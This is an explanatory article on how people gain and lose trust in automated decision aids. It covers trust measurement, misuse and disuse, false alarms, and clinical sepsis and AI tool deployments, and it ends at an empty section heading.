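# How people gain and lose trust in automated decision aids

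## What is trust in a decision aid, and how is it measured?

An automated decision aid is a system that gives a person a recommendation, warning or forecast but leaves the decision to them. Examples include cockpit collision alerts and software that marks suspicious bags at an airport or estimates a patient's risk of cancer. Decision aids are a kind of automation, which *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021), following Parasuraman and Riley (1997), defines as a machine's execution of a function that a human used to carry out. Unlike an autopilot, which does the flying itself, a decision aid has no effect until somebody acts on its advice. The quality of the final decisions therefore depends partly on the aid's reliability, meaning the share of cases in which it is right, and partly on how people respond to its output.

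Sustained experimental work on this second part began in the late 1980s and early 1990s, as computers brought complex automation to many more workplaces. Most of the experiments are in engineering psychology. They cover how people come to trust such systems, how that trust changes when people see an error, and why some people then ignore an aid that is still more accurate than they are.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action

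The usual definition of trust comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. The review defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. Both conditions are necessary because someone who can check every answer without effort, or who loses nothing when an answer is wrong, does not need trust.

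Other definitions of trust are also in use. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, writing about organisations in 1995, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which makes it an intention, and some researchers have treated it as a behaviour. To distinguish these views, Lee and See used a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour, with other influences along the way. In their account, trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of following the aid's advice or letting it decide.

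People's trust in a decision aid can differ from their reliance on it. A nurse who has seen a risk score turn out right for months may trust it and mean to consult it, but have no time to open the program on a crowded night. A colleague who doubts the same score may follow it anyway because the hospital requires it. A researcher who inferred trust from use alone would misjudge both of them. Lee and See list workload, the effort of engaging the automation and the operator's self-confidence among the factors that affect whether trust leads to reliance. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023) reports that trust and reliance tend to rise and fall together, but that the strength of the link varies widely.

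In their review, Lee and See describe three kinds of information that can support trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does, including its past reliability. Process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it. A person who knows only about performance has little other basis for trust when performance declines, and Lee and See suggest that trust with a single basis is more fragile than trust with several.

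Trust in a decision aid should be calibrated, meaning that it closely matches the aid's reliability, so higher trust is not always better. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also describe resolution, which is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Someone who trusts an aid that is right 60 per cent of the time about as much as one that is right 95 per cent of the time has poor resolution, even if their trust happens to be well calibrated for one of the two.

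### Misuse and disuse

Badly calibrated trust can lead to two kinds of bad reliance. Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underutilisation "disuse". In terms of outcomes, misuse is following an aid when ignoring it would give better results, and disuse is ignoring an aid when following it would give better results. A third term, "abuse", covers designers and managers who automate a function without regard for the people who must work with the result.

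Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 cases, its user is right in 80 when working alone, and the user must pick one source for all 100. A user who relies on their own judgement loses ten correct decisions through disuse. If instead the user is right in 90 cases and the aid in 80, a user who always follows the aid loses ten correct decisions through misuse. Whether an aid with a reliability of 80 per cent is worth following therefore depends on the user's own accuracy, and researchers cannot establish disuse without knowing how well people do alone.

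Outside the laboratory, people can usually decide case by case whether to follow the aid. In the first example, the aid is right in 90 of 100 cases and the user in 80. If their mistakes are independent, both are right in 72 cases, only the aid in 18, only the user in 8, and neither in 2. Always following the aid still yields 90 correct decisions, but someone who could always tell which was right would make 98.

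Much recent work on AI advice adopts this second standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured reliance this way. In them, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. This standard is severe because the user who always follows the better aid has chosen the better of the two sources, but still accepts wrong advice ten times, often with no way to spot it.

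### False alarms and misses

An aid that gives warnings can make two kinds of error, which a single reliability figure does not distinguish. A false alarm is a warning about something that is not there, and a miss is a failure to warn about something that is. The table gives invented counts for an aid that screens 1,000 bags, 20 of which hold a forbidden item.

| | Forbidden item in the bag | No forbidden item |
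|---|---|---|
| Aid gives a warning | 18 correct warnings | 98 false alarms |
| Aid gives no warning | 2 misses | 882 correct silences |

The aid classifies 900 of the 1,000 bags correctly, so its reliability is 90 per cent. It computes a score for each bag and gives a warning when the score passes a threshold. If the designer raises the threshold and changes nothing else, false alarms might fall from 98 to 20, while misses rise from 2 to 6 of the 20 items. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect. Only a detector that produces better scores could reduce both kinds of error at once.

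Reliability has risen to 97.4 per cent, although three times as many forbidden items now get through. An aid that never gave a warning would be correct for 98 per cent of the bags.

The hazard's rarity causes this oddity and also a good deal of distrust. At the lower threshold, the aid catches nine in ten forbidden items and wrongly marks one in ten harmless bags. Yet 98 of its 116 warnings are false, so a guard who opens the marked bags finds nothing in more than five out of six. If half of the bags had held a forbidden item, the same aid would have given 450 correct warnings and 50 false alarms.

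Parasuraman and Riley identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and traced many of them to designers who set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is. Designers of safety systems have a reason to set the threshold low, since a missed hazard may do far more harm than a needless check. But *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) points out that false alarms can lead to a "cry-wolf" effect, in which operators start to ignore the warnings altogether.

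### Questionnaires and ratings

Researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so they ask about it or infer it from behaviour. Some also record brain activity or other bodily signals, but this is much less common. The best-known questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998; journal version 2000). The team wanted to base its scale on data about what people mean by trust, whereas earlier questionnaires were based on theory. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English first helped to assemble a list of words. Another 120 participants rated how closely 96 words were related to trust or to distrust, and 30 more compared, in pairs, the 30 words most closely related to either. The team then wrote twelve statements based on groups of words that people found similar, including "The system is deceptive"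 and "The system is dependable".

Ratings for trust and distrust had correlations of about −0.95, and Jian and colleagues concluded that the two are opposites on one dimension. Kohn and colleagues, however, cite an argument that a person can hold both at once.

The scale has other weaknesses. Expert reviewers for *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, George Mason University's catalogue of questionnaires, objected that the developers never reported how they turned words into statements and may not have tested the statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (2019) that the original form skews answers towards positive ratings. Some of the wording also fits machines poorly. A guard who finds it absurd to call a bag scanner deceptive will reject the statement that it is deceptive, and the rejection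 counts as trust.

Muir and Moray's 1996 questionnaire, by contrast, takes its core components (predictability, dependability and faith) from research on romantic partners. Muir and Moray added competence, responsibility and reliability. One item, in a version for decision aids, concerns how far the user can predict the aid's behaviour "from moment to moment". Several items thus measure beliefs about performance, which come before trust in Lee and See's sequence. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) observes that other questionnaires mix questions about attitude with questions about intention, which comes after trust in that sequence.

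*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) shows these differences. In the study, 75 adults identified pictures they had seen before, with advice from an aid that was right in 70, 80 or 90 per cent of cases. After each of 40 trials, they marked their trust on a line running from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely". At the end they filled in adapted versions of both questionnaires. The table shows the group means, with marks on the line converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

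| Reliability of the aid | Line, after the last trial | Jian questionnaire | Muir and Moray questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 64.9 | 72.1 |

All three measures put the groups in the right order, but the gap between the least and the most reliable aid is 25 points on the line, about 14 on the Jian questionnaire and about 19 on Muir and Moray's. Individual answers varied a great deal (the standard deviations run from 12 to 26 points), so the exact gaps deserve little weight. A more general problem is that these scales don't show whether trust is calibrated to the aid's reliability. People who used the 80 per cent aid gave it 74 on one measure and 54 on another, but neither score establishes that they trusted it too little, because a point on these scales is not a percentage of correct answers. Some researchers therefore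 ask people to estimate the aid's reliability, which can be compared directly with its actual reliability. That estimate is a belief, however, and may not match the person's attitude or behaviour.

Asking people to rate their trust after every trial shows how it changes, which a single questionnaire at the end cannot. Two people might both rate their trust at 70 after forty cases, even though one started at 50 and climbed steadily while the other started at 95, dropped to 40 when the aid made an error in the tenth case, and spent the remaining thirty cases recovering. A researcher with only the final ratings would miss the size of the drop, its timing and the speed of the recovery, and would conclude that both people had responded to the aid in the same way. Asking people afterwards how their trust changed is a poor substitute because they may misremember, and *From Trust in Automation to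 Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists recall bias among the known limits of questionnaires. Researchers needed repeated ratings to show that an error usually lowers trust by more than a correct answer raises it.

Measuring trust after each case requires a cruder question. Completing a twelve-item questionnaire forty times would be impractical, so participants mark their trust on a single line instead. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a single item may not capture every component of trust. A ten-point drop could mean that the user now thinks the aid is less competent, or only that it is less predictable. Reporting trust after each case may also make people watch the aid's errors more closely than they otherwise would.

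### Agreement and paid choice

Researchers can measure reliance without self-report. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of cases in which the person's final decision matches the aid's advice. In the earlier example, the user is right in 80 of 100 cases and the aid in 90. If each case has only two possible answers, they will give the same answer in 74 cases even if the user never looks at the aid. Agreement can therefore be high without any reliance, simply because the user and the aid are both usually right.

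The remedy is to have people answer, see the advice, and then answer again. Researchers can then count how often people switch in the 26 cases where their first answer and the advice disagree. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this kind of sequence. Researchers still need to check whether the advice was correct, because a person who adopts wrong advice as readily as right advice will have a high switching rate. The rate also doesn't show whether people switched because they were confident in the aid or because their first answer was a guess.

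In a paid choice, participants earn money for correct answers and must decide whether the aid's answers or their own will count. This is the most direct measure of disuse, because the researcher can compare the decision with the accuracy of both and calculate the money lost. But the choice depends on participants' confidence in themselves as well as their trust in the aid. Yang and colleagues recount earlier experiments which found that operators use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves, and take manual control when it does not. A participant who chooses their own answers may think badly of the aid, think well of it but better of themselves, or simply prefer to do the task. The choice is also all or nothing, so a large fall in trust goes undetected if it doesn't change the participant's decision, while a tiny fall that does change it looks like outright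 rejection.

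## How do people come to trust a new decision aid?

People usually have an opinion of a decision aid before it gives them any advice. They have beliefs about machines in general, and they may have heard what a vendor, manager or colleague thinks of this one. At this stage, their trust can match the aid's reliability only by luck or because someone else has tested the aid and passed on the result.

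### Expectations before first use

The best-known measurement of such expectations comes from Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), who ran three experiments with nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. An earlier report on the same research, *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), describes the task. Students saw about 200 photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army base, each for about three-quarters of a second, and judged whether each one contained a soldier. About half did, with the soldier camouflaged to varying degrees. The researchers told some students that a "contrast detector", a computer routine that scanned each picture for signs of a person, would help them. They told the others that they would see the previous participant's answers. Both groups heard that their aid was not perfect.

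Before they started, participants estimated how many errors their aid would make in the 200 trials. The average estimate was 14.19 for the automated aid and 46.17 for the human one, or about 93 and 77 per cent correct, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Despite the warning, participants expected the machine to make fewer than a third as many errors as the person.

The human aid was a previous participant, not a trained observer, so 46 errors may have been a sensible guess about someone who had only glimpsed each picture. The low figure for the machine is more informative than the gap between the two. Not everyone starts out so hopeful, however. The 2001 report notes individual differences and cites earlier work, including a 1973 study by Halpin, Johnson and Thornberry, in which people had negative expectations of automation.

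Dzindolet and colleagues found that participants reported favouring automated aids over human ones, but their performance showed more disuse of the automated aids. To explain this, the researchers introduced the perfect automation schema. A schema is a set of prior beliefs that affects what a person notices and how they interpret it, and this one is the belief that machines make almost no errors. Someone with this belief would think well of an automated aid at first and then find its errors striking. If each aid makes 30 errors in 200 trials, then given the average expectations above, a user of the automated aid sees about twice as many errors as they expected, while a user of the human aid sees about a third fewer.

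The researchers inferred this from behaviour, since they assumed the schema and did not measure it. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (2015) reported that no measure yet existed and developed a questionnaire for two proposed components. These are high expectations of automation and all-or-none thinking, which is roughly the belief that a machine either works perfectly or doesn't work. The two need not go together. For example, a guard might expect a bag scanner to be right 95 times in 100 and accept the five errors, whereas a colleague with the same expectation who also thinks in all-or-none terms would treat the first error as proof of a defect. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that later experiments have produced evidence both for and against the schema.

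Dzindolet and colleagues called the optimistic expectation a "bias toward automation". The term is easy to confuse with "automation bias", which Mosier and Skitka coined in 1996 for using an automated cue as a shortcut instead of searching carefully for information. A tired guard who waves through every bag the scanner leaves unmarked shows automation bias, whatever they think of the scanner. The 2001 report predicts that people would take the same shortcut with advice from another person.

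High expectations also don't guarantee that people will use an aid. People weigh their trust in the aid against their confidence in themselves, and the 2001 report calls the outcome the aid's perceived utility. Because people tend to overestimate their own ability, they may still trust themselves more than an aid they rate at 93 per cent. This matters with experienced professionals, who have good reason to think well of their own judgement.

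### Three layers of trust

Trust has sources other than people's expectations of machines in general. *Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) reviews 127 experiments from 101 papers and groups the influences on trust into three layers: dispositional, situational and learned.

Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, whatever the system. For example, one security guard may assume that any new scanner works until there is evidence that it doesn't, and so initially trust it more than a colleague who assumes the opposite.

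Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the difficulty of the task, the workload and the risk. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports a survey of 57 people who work in acute hospital care. Of these, 75 per cent trusted AI somewhat or strongly for stable patients on a ward, but only 44 per cent did for critically ill patients in intensive care. Strong distrust rose from 2 to 12 per cent. The same people answered about both groups of patients, so differences in disposition cannot explain the gap.

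Learned trust comes from what a person knows about the particular system. Hoff and Bashir divide it into initial trust, which forms before use from sources such as the system's reputation, and dynamic trust, which changes during use. A nurse who has heard good reports of a sepsis alert has some learned trust on the first day, and may have more or less after three months of seeing which patients develop sepsis.

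The layers can also interact. Pak and colleagues (2017), in *Does the Domain of Technology Impact User Trust?*, compared young adults, older adults and military personnel across consumer electronics, banking, transport and health. Trust depended on the combination of the domain, the user group, the system's reliability and whether it supplied information or a decision. How students respond to an aid when looking at photographs of soldiers may therefore be a poor guide to how doctors will respond to a medical aid, even if the two aids are equally accurate.

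### Accuracy as staff encounter it

In a workplace, colleagues, managers, existing routines and responsibility for the outcome can also affect whether people trust a decision aid. Some of the most detailed accounts of adoption concern hospital aids for detecting sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis kills many patients and early treatment is essential, but there is no definitive test, so doctors often have to act on incomplete evidence.

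Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at a 285-bed hospital in the United States between October 2018 and April 2019. All of them had spent at least six months using the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which applies machine learning to patients' records to estimate their risk of sepsis. TREWS had replaced an alert that fired whenever a patient met a fixed list of criteria, often repeatedly for the same patient. All 20 thought TREWS was better. Most could not say how its logic differed from that of the old alert, and some wrongly believed that it also checked measurements against fixed thresholds. They had learned what to expect from TREWS by watching how it behaved with different kinds of patients.

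Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS detected 82 per cent of sepsis cases, but only 38 per cent of the alerts that clinicians evaluated were for patients with sepsis. This would have disappointed anyone who expected near-perfection, but these clinicians remembered the previous system. Henry and colleagues had no records with which to compare the two directly, though evaluations of criteria similar to the old system's at other hospitals found that fewer than 20 per cent of the patients flagged had sepsis. Experience with a poor predecessor may have given the staff a more realistic standard than the perfect automation schema, in which machines make no errors.

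Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight nurses and seven emergency physicians at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina about a system called Sepsis Watch, beginning four months after its launch. The nurses, who belonged to the hospital's rapid response team, monitored emergency patients' risk scores from another part of the hospital and phoned the physician in charge when a score was high. They generally thought the model was accurate and better than earlier tools, but the physicians trusted it less. One physician recalled at least two patients who had gone to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch. Another had noticed that calls tended to come about an hour after ordering blood cultures, and suspected that the model was reacting to the physician's own suspicion of infection.

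The nurses and physicians had probably seen different samples of the model's work. One nurse described many patients who arrived in the cardiac intensive care unit from the emergency department after Sepsis Watch had flagged them. These were successes, and the nurses also received data on the programme's results. The physicians dealt with the model's false alarms and remembered its misses. Several asked for feedback on cases of sepsis that they had missed and the model had caught.

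Other differences between the groups make it hard to isolate the effect of this one from fifteen interviews. The nurses had extensive in-person training, while the physicians heard about the programme in meetings and by email. Three of the eight nurses had helped develop it, compared with one of the seven physicians. The nurses also enjoyed their new role, whereas for the physicians each call was an interruption. Still, both groups had seen the model's overall performance figures before the launch, so seeing a good average was not enough to produce equal trust.

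In a more recent study, *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) conducted 43 interviews in one department of a public hospital in Brisbane, Australia, before, during and after the introduction of a commercial system that flags possible abnormalities on chest scans. Early on, staff mostly raised organisational problems. During and after the rollout, concerns about accuracy, information overload and poor connections with other software became more prominent. The researchers counted 56 barriers and 18 helpful factors in 16 interviews before the introduction, and 82 barriers and 33 helpful factors in 18 interviews afterwards. Some clinicians came to use the system as a second check, but inconsistent performance, weak communication and doubts about legal responsibility continued to limit trust. Only nine people took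 part in more than one round, so part of the change may reflect who was interviewed.

Accuracy affects acceptance mostly through the cases that staff encounter. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (2025), a review of health workers' views, lists frequent false alarms and the resulting fatigue among the reasons for poor acceptance of electronic warnings.

### Testing, endorsement and fit with the work

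A single doctor sees too few cases to measure an aid's reliability, so most staff depend partly on other people's judgement. Many of the clinicians Henry and colleagues interviewed used TREWS because a colleague or department head had endorsed it, or because they had read how its developers had built and validated it. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled the physician's own. This matters because a model that is accurate in one hospital may be less accurate in another with different patients or record-keeping.

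People interviewed in other studies made the same demand. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026), participants said their trust depended on local validation and institutional endorsement, and a senior cardiologist wanted proof that AI works safely "in our patients and in our hospital". *What are the views of cancer care administrators and clinicians in England* (2026) reports interviews and a focus group with 18 people about a proposed tool that predicts liver and kidney problems during chemotherapy. They wanted evidence that the tool's predictions were accurate.

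People may come to trust a decision aid for reasons other than those they give in advance. In the 2026 survey of acute-care staff, 79 per cent agreed that understanding an AI system's outputs increases trust. Users of TREWS mostly did without such understanding. They did not think that knowing the system's reasoning in a particular case would change their decisions, and they lacked the time to explore the display of the factors behind each alert. They may have managed without this understanding because they could examine the patient instead.

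An endorsement is a good reason to trust an aid only if the person giving it has good evidence. If ten doctors adopt an aid because their department head recommends it, their agreement adds no evidence beyond what the head already had. A new colleague who sees ten satisfied users may still mistake them for ten independent tests of the aid.

A decision aid can become much more widely used even when the aid itself barely changes. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) examined a tool at 16 Kenyan clinics run by Penda Health, a private provider. When a clinician pressed a button, the tool sent the patient's details to GPT-4, a large language model, and returned advice on diagnosis or treatment. Between February and October 2024, its use rose from 4 to 47 per cent of visits. Penda's only change to the tool in that time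 was a new option in September, which clinicians hardly used, so improved accuracy is unlikely to explain the increase. Obong'o and colleagues emphasise organised support for the change, including "clinical champions", who promote a tool among their colleagues. In interviews, clinicians also said their confidence had grown over time.

How well the tool fitted the work also mattered in these clinics. Busy clinicians had complained that the original answers were too long, so Penda added a summary of at most one paragraph, which accounted for 61 per cent of all requests during the study. Clinicians used the tool mainly for difficult or unclear cases and often skipped it when a case looked familiar. Skipping it saves time, but the tool then can't help when a case is not what it seems. *Artificial intelligence in primary care* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that clinicians judged AI on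 whether it suited their workflow and left the decision to them, as well as on its technical capability.

A sepsis warning is most useful before the patient looks ill, but that is also when a doctor is least able to check it. One nurse at Duke complained that physicians would not treat patients whose vital signs were stable, although the aim was to act before they became unstable. A doctor at the bedside cannot tell a correct early warning from a false alarm, and may never find out which it was if the patient is treated and does not develop sepsis. The version of TREWS that Henry and colleagues studied partly avoided this problem by waiting for a sign of organ dysfunction, a change that followed feedback from clinicians. Its alerts came somewhat later, but staff could verify them. When the interviewers asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians suggested evidence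 from a clinical trial, or the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who later had sepsis.

The Duke physicians were also reluctant because they thought emergency physicians at large academic hospitals were already good at recognising sepsis. They thought the tool would be more useful to trainees or to hospitals with fewer resources. In the terms of the 2001 report, its perceived utility was low because they rated themselves highly. They may have been right, but the interviews did not measure how well they detected sepsis on their own, so it is unclear whether their resistance was disuse or a reasonable preference for their own judgement.

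### What users, managers and patients can observe

People can reasonably disagree about a new aid because they see different parts of its record. Front-line users each see only a few cases. Suppose 100 physicians each treat four patients with sepsis, using an aid that detects 82 per cent of sepsis cases, as TREWS did. If misses are independent, about 45 of the physicians will see the aid catch every case, about 40 will see it miss one, and about 15 will see it miss two or more, which is at least half of their cases.

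Managers who buy or oversee the aid can see its average performance across all of these physicians, which is much better evidence of its reliability. But averages omit things that users know, such as whether an alert came after the doctor had already started treatment. Measures of use can also be mistaken for measures of approval. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89 per cent of TREWS alerts, compared with the response rates of 6 to 45 per cent that Henry and colleagues give for most alert systems. However, an evaluation could be a dismissal, and only 53 per cent of all alerts received one within an hour. The 89 per cent figure shows that staff paid attention to the alerts, but it is weak evidence of how far they trusted them.

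This difference in position affects how managers explain resistance. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026), a review, describes research by Joshi and colleagues with 21 leaders at 15 US medical centres who had helped to introduce sepsis aids. The leaders saw clinician acceptance as an especially important barrier and reported greater distrust of machine-learning models than of simpler rules. A manager who looks at a good average is likely to see reluctant staff as the problem. The staff may be responding to missed cases and interruptions that the average doesn't show, or they may be giving too much weight to a few memorable cases. A hospital would have to compare users' complaints with the full record of alerts and outcomes to tell which.

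Managers don't always have a good average either. Before fully introducing the system, the Brisbane hospital tried it with four radiologists, who anecdotally reported positive experiences. Four people's impressions are closer to what a user knows than to what a manager needs to know. At Duke, the leadership assembled a team of clinicians, statisticians and engineers. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* reports that aligning the people involved, building trusting relationships and training staff took significant investment.

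Patients often see only their own case and may not know that an aid was involved. A patient whose sepsis went undetected cannot tell whether the aid misses one case in five or one in a hundred, and one who was treated early cannot tell whether they needed the treatment. At an airport, by contrast, passengers experience a false alarm when a guard opens their bag for no reason, but no one in the queue can see a miss.

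Researchers know less about patients because they have mostly interviewed staff. Sandhu and colleagues list the absence of patients as a limitation of their study, and Obong'o and colleagues used routine satisfaction scores. The score at Penda's clinics started at 73 per cent in February 2024 and ended at 78 per cent in September, moving between 70 and 80 per cent over that period. One clinician credited the tool with better scores. But many other things affect patient satisfaction, and a satisfied patient may have received the wrong diagnosis.

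### Is early acceptance well founded?

People's trust in a new aid is well founded if they would have trusted a worse one less. Widespread use alone doesn't show this, and some laboratory evidence suggests that people's early reliance on an aid can depend very little on how reliable it is. In one version of the soldier task, the researchers told participants that their aid was right in 60, 75 or 90 per cent of cases and showed them its answer before they gave their own. According to the 2001 report, participants did not rely more on the more reliable aids. Overall, their estimated probability of error was 27 per cent when the aid was wrong and 13 per cent when it was right, so they were more likely to follow any given wrong answer than to reject any given correct one.

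The same report describes a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in which participants carried out two flight tasks by hand while automation handled a third. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, participants relied on it too much, whether it was correct 87.5 per cent of the time or only 56.25 per cent. Those whose automation alternated between the two levels were more vigilant. Overreliance disappeared when participants had only the automated task to supervise, which suggests that they had been too busy to check the automation. Busy hospital staff may also be too busy to check a decision aid.

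In workplaces, early acceptance can also come from high expectations. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), focus group members considered OpenEvidence, a tool that summarises medical research, trustworthy because it gives citations and, they believed, does not "hallucinate", or invent information, as other AI tools do. Citations are a reasonable ground for trust if clinicians follow them up. The belief that a tool never invents anything is close to the perfect automation schema, and it gives clinicians much less reason to check.

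People may also use a new aid because they are told to. Nurses at Duke had to monitor Sepsis Watch as part of their job, and TREWS prompted clinicians to confirm, dismiss or pause each alert. When use is required, it is a poor guide to trust, as in the earlier example of the nurse who follows a risk score because the hospital insists. Required use may still lead to learned trust, because people see how well the aid works.

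Novelty is a less convincing explanation for the Kenyan results. If clinicians had used the tool out of curiosity, use would probably have peaked early, but it started low and rose over eight months. That rise does not show whether use lasted. The ratings are harder to interpret. Clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 99.5 per cent of the answers they rated, but they rated only 31 per cent of all answers, and a thumbs-up does not mean the advice was correct. Some of the researchers also worked for Penda Health. The study is good evidence that clinicians came to find the tool useful, but it cannot show that their trust matched its reliability.

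Of these deployments, TREWS offers the strongest case that users' acceptance was well founded. Its users had months of experience, could check alerts against the patient in front of them, and had an inferior alert for comparison. Adoption also remained high at five hospitals over two years. This evidence calls for caution, however, because the interviews covered only clinicians at one site who agreed to take part, and the paper lists a company, Bayesian Health, among its authors' affiliations. The interviews also did not test whether users could tell correct alerts from false ones. To test this, researchers would need to record each clinician's judgement before and after an alert and compare both with the patient's eventual diagnosis.

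## Why does a visible error cause distrust of a reliable aid?

Clinicians who had used TREWS for months tolerated its frequent false alarms, but in the laboratory people often lose trust in a good aid once they see it err. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues reported three studies in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), in which Cameron University students again looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain, this time with an automated aid. At first the students thought the aid was trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

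Disappointment alone is a weak explanation. Students in the team's earlier research expected an automated aid to make about 14 errors in 200 slides, so an aid that made 20 would have disappointed them. But it would still be more accurate than a student who made 40. Someone who only lowered their estimate of the aid's accuracy from 93 to 90 per cent would have no reason to abandon it.

### Choosing the less accurate source

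Some students rejected a better aid even when money depended on the choice. Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) describe experiments from 1999 in which students looked at slides, decided whether each one showed a soldier and rated their confidence before seeing the aid's answer. After about 200 slides, the researchers told some of them how many errors they and the aid had made. Each student then chose whether their own answers or the aid's would count in ten randomly selected trials, with 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct answer. Of those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81 per cent chose their own answers. In another 1999 experiment, by Moes, Knox, Pierce and Beck, 67 per cent of students ignored an aid after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had.

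These percentages do not measure distrust alone. If a student is right in 80 per cent of cases and the aid in 90 per cent, the student can expect coupons worth $4.00 from their own answers and $4.50 from the aid's. Some people might give up 50 cents to be paid for their own work. When the researchers asked for written reasons in one of the experiments, 23 per cent of participants said that they trusted the aid less than themselves, a substantial share but well short of 81 per cent.

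The timing of the advice may also have mattered. In the version of the soldier task where students saw the aid's answer before giving their own, misuse was more common than disuse. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference to automation bias, since students can use an answer that arrives first as a shortcut. Students who have already settled on "absent" before reading the aid's answer of "present" may also well favour their own judgement. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the researchers measured case-by-case decisions in one version and a single choice between two sources in the other.

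### Users can check only what they already know

The distrust most plausibly depended on which of the aid's errors students could recognise. In the 1999 procedure, students saw the aid's answer after each slide but received the error counts only at the end, if at all. Until then, they had to judge the aid by what they had seen.

1. A soldier stands in plain view. The student spots him and is sure of it.
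2. The aid answers "absent", and the student knows that this is wrong.
3. The student infers that an aid that overlooks an obvious soldier must be even worse at finding a hidden one.
4. On a later slide the student sees only bushes, and the aid answers "present". The aid is right, but the student can't tell, and may take the answer for another mistake.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. A student gets all 100 easy slides right but only 60 of 100 hard ones. The aid gets 90 of each kind right, and its errors on the hard slides are independent of the student's.

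| | Easy slides | Hard slides | All slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student is right | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| Aid is right | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Student and aid disagree | 10 | 42 | 52 |
| Aid is right when they disagree | 0 | 36 | 36 |

The aid is right in 90 per cent of all cases and the student in 80 per cent. But the student can confidently judge the aid's answers only on the easy slides, where the aid has made ten errors and the student none. The aid's whole advantage comes from the hard slides. It correctly answers 36 of the 40 hard slides that the student gets wrong, but the student cannot tell those 36 answers from errors.

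The aid looks even worse to a student who also marks the hard slides, using their own answers as the key. This gives the student a perfect score and counts the 42 disagreements on those slides as errors by the aid. Adding the ten real errors on the easy slides lowers the aid's apparent reliability to 74 per cent.

The ten visible errors correctly suggest that the student is better than the aid on easy slides. A student who kept their own answers on those slides and took the aid's answers on the hard ones would get 190 right, more than either would alone. The mistake is to distrust the aid on the hard slides too, where a student who ignores it loses 30 correct answers.

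Two aids with the same reliability could therefore earn very different amounts of trust. An aid that got 98 of 100 easy slides and 82 of 100 hard ones right would also be correct in 180 of 200 cases. The student would catch only two obvious errors, even though the aid would be less help on the hard slides, where the student needs help most.

People do seem to judge advice against their own answers when they have no better standard. *AI, Take the Wheel (2026)* examined teams of people who answered questions with advice from two AI systems. Overall, the teams failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9 per cent of the cases where it could have helped them. When one of the systems agreed with a team's wrong answer, that figure rose to 64.5 per cent. Some of this may have been reasonable, since a team that has one system agreeing with it and one disagreeing has two opinions to one in favour of its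 answer. But the agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the teams could not tell whether the system that agreed with them was right.

The teams also judged the systems' explanations by surface features, such as whether they contained quotations. Coherent reasoning and signs that the system had understood the question were better guides to whether the answer was correct. A person who cannot check an answer may still feel able to judge its presentation, and so become more confident without learning much about its accuracy.

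People do not distrust an aid just because they cannot check it. In the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people talked to an AI adviser over repeated trials and adjusted their reliance to the quality of its advice only when the researchers gave them the correct answers. Without that feedback, they found a consistently wrong model just as persuasive as a consistently right one. Being right made an adviser more persuasive only in interactive conversations where the participant was already confident of the true answer.

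The same limitation can therefore lead to either misuse or disuse. A user who can check nothing can go on trusting a poor aid. Users can also lose trust in a good aid if they can check only the easy cases. This was probably true of the students in the soldier task, since some soldiers were easy to see and others were not.

### Showing the record and explaining the errors

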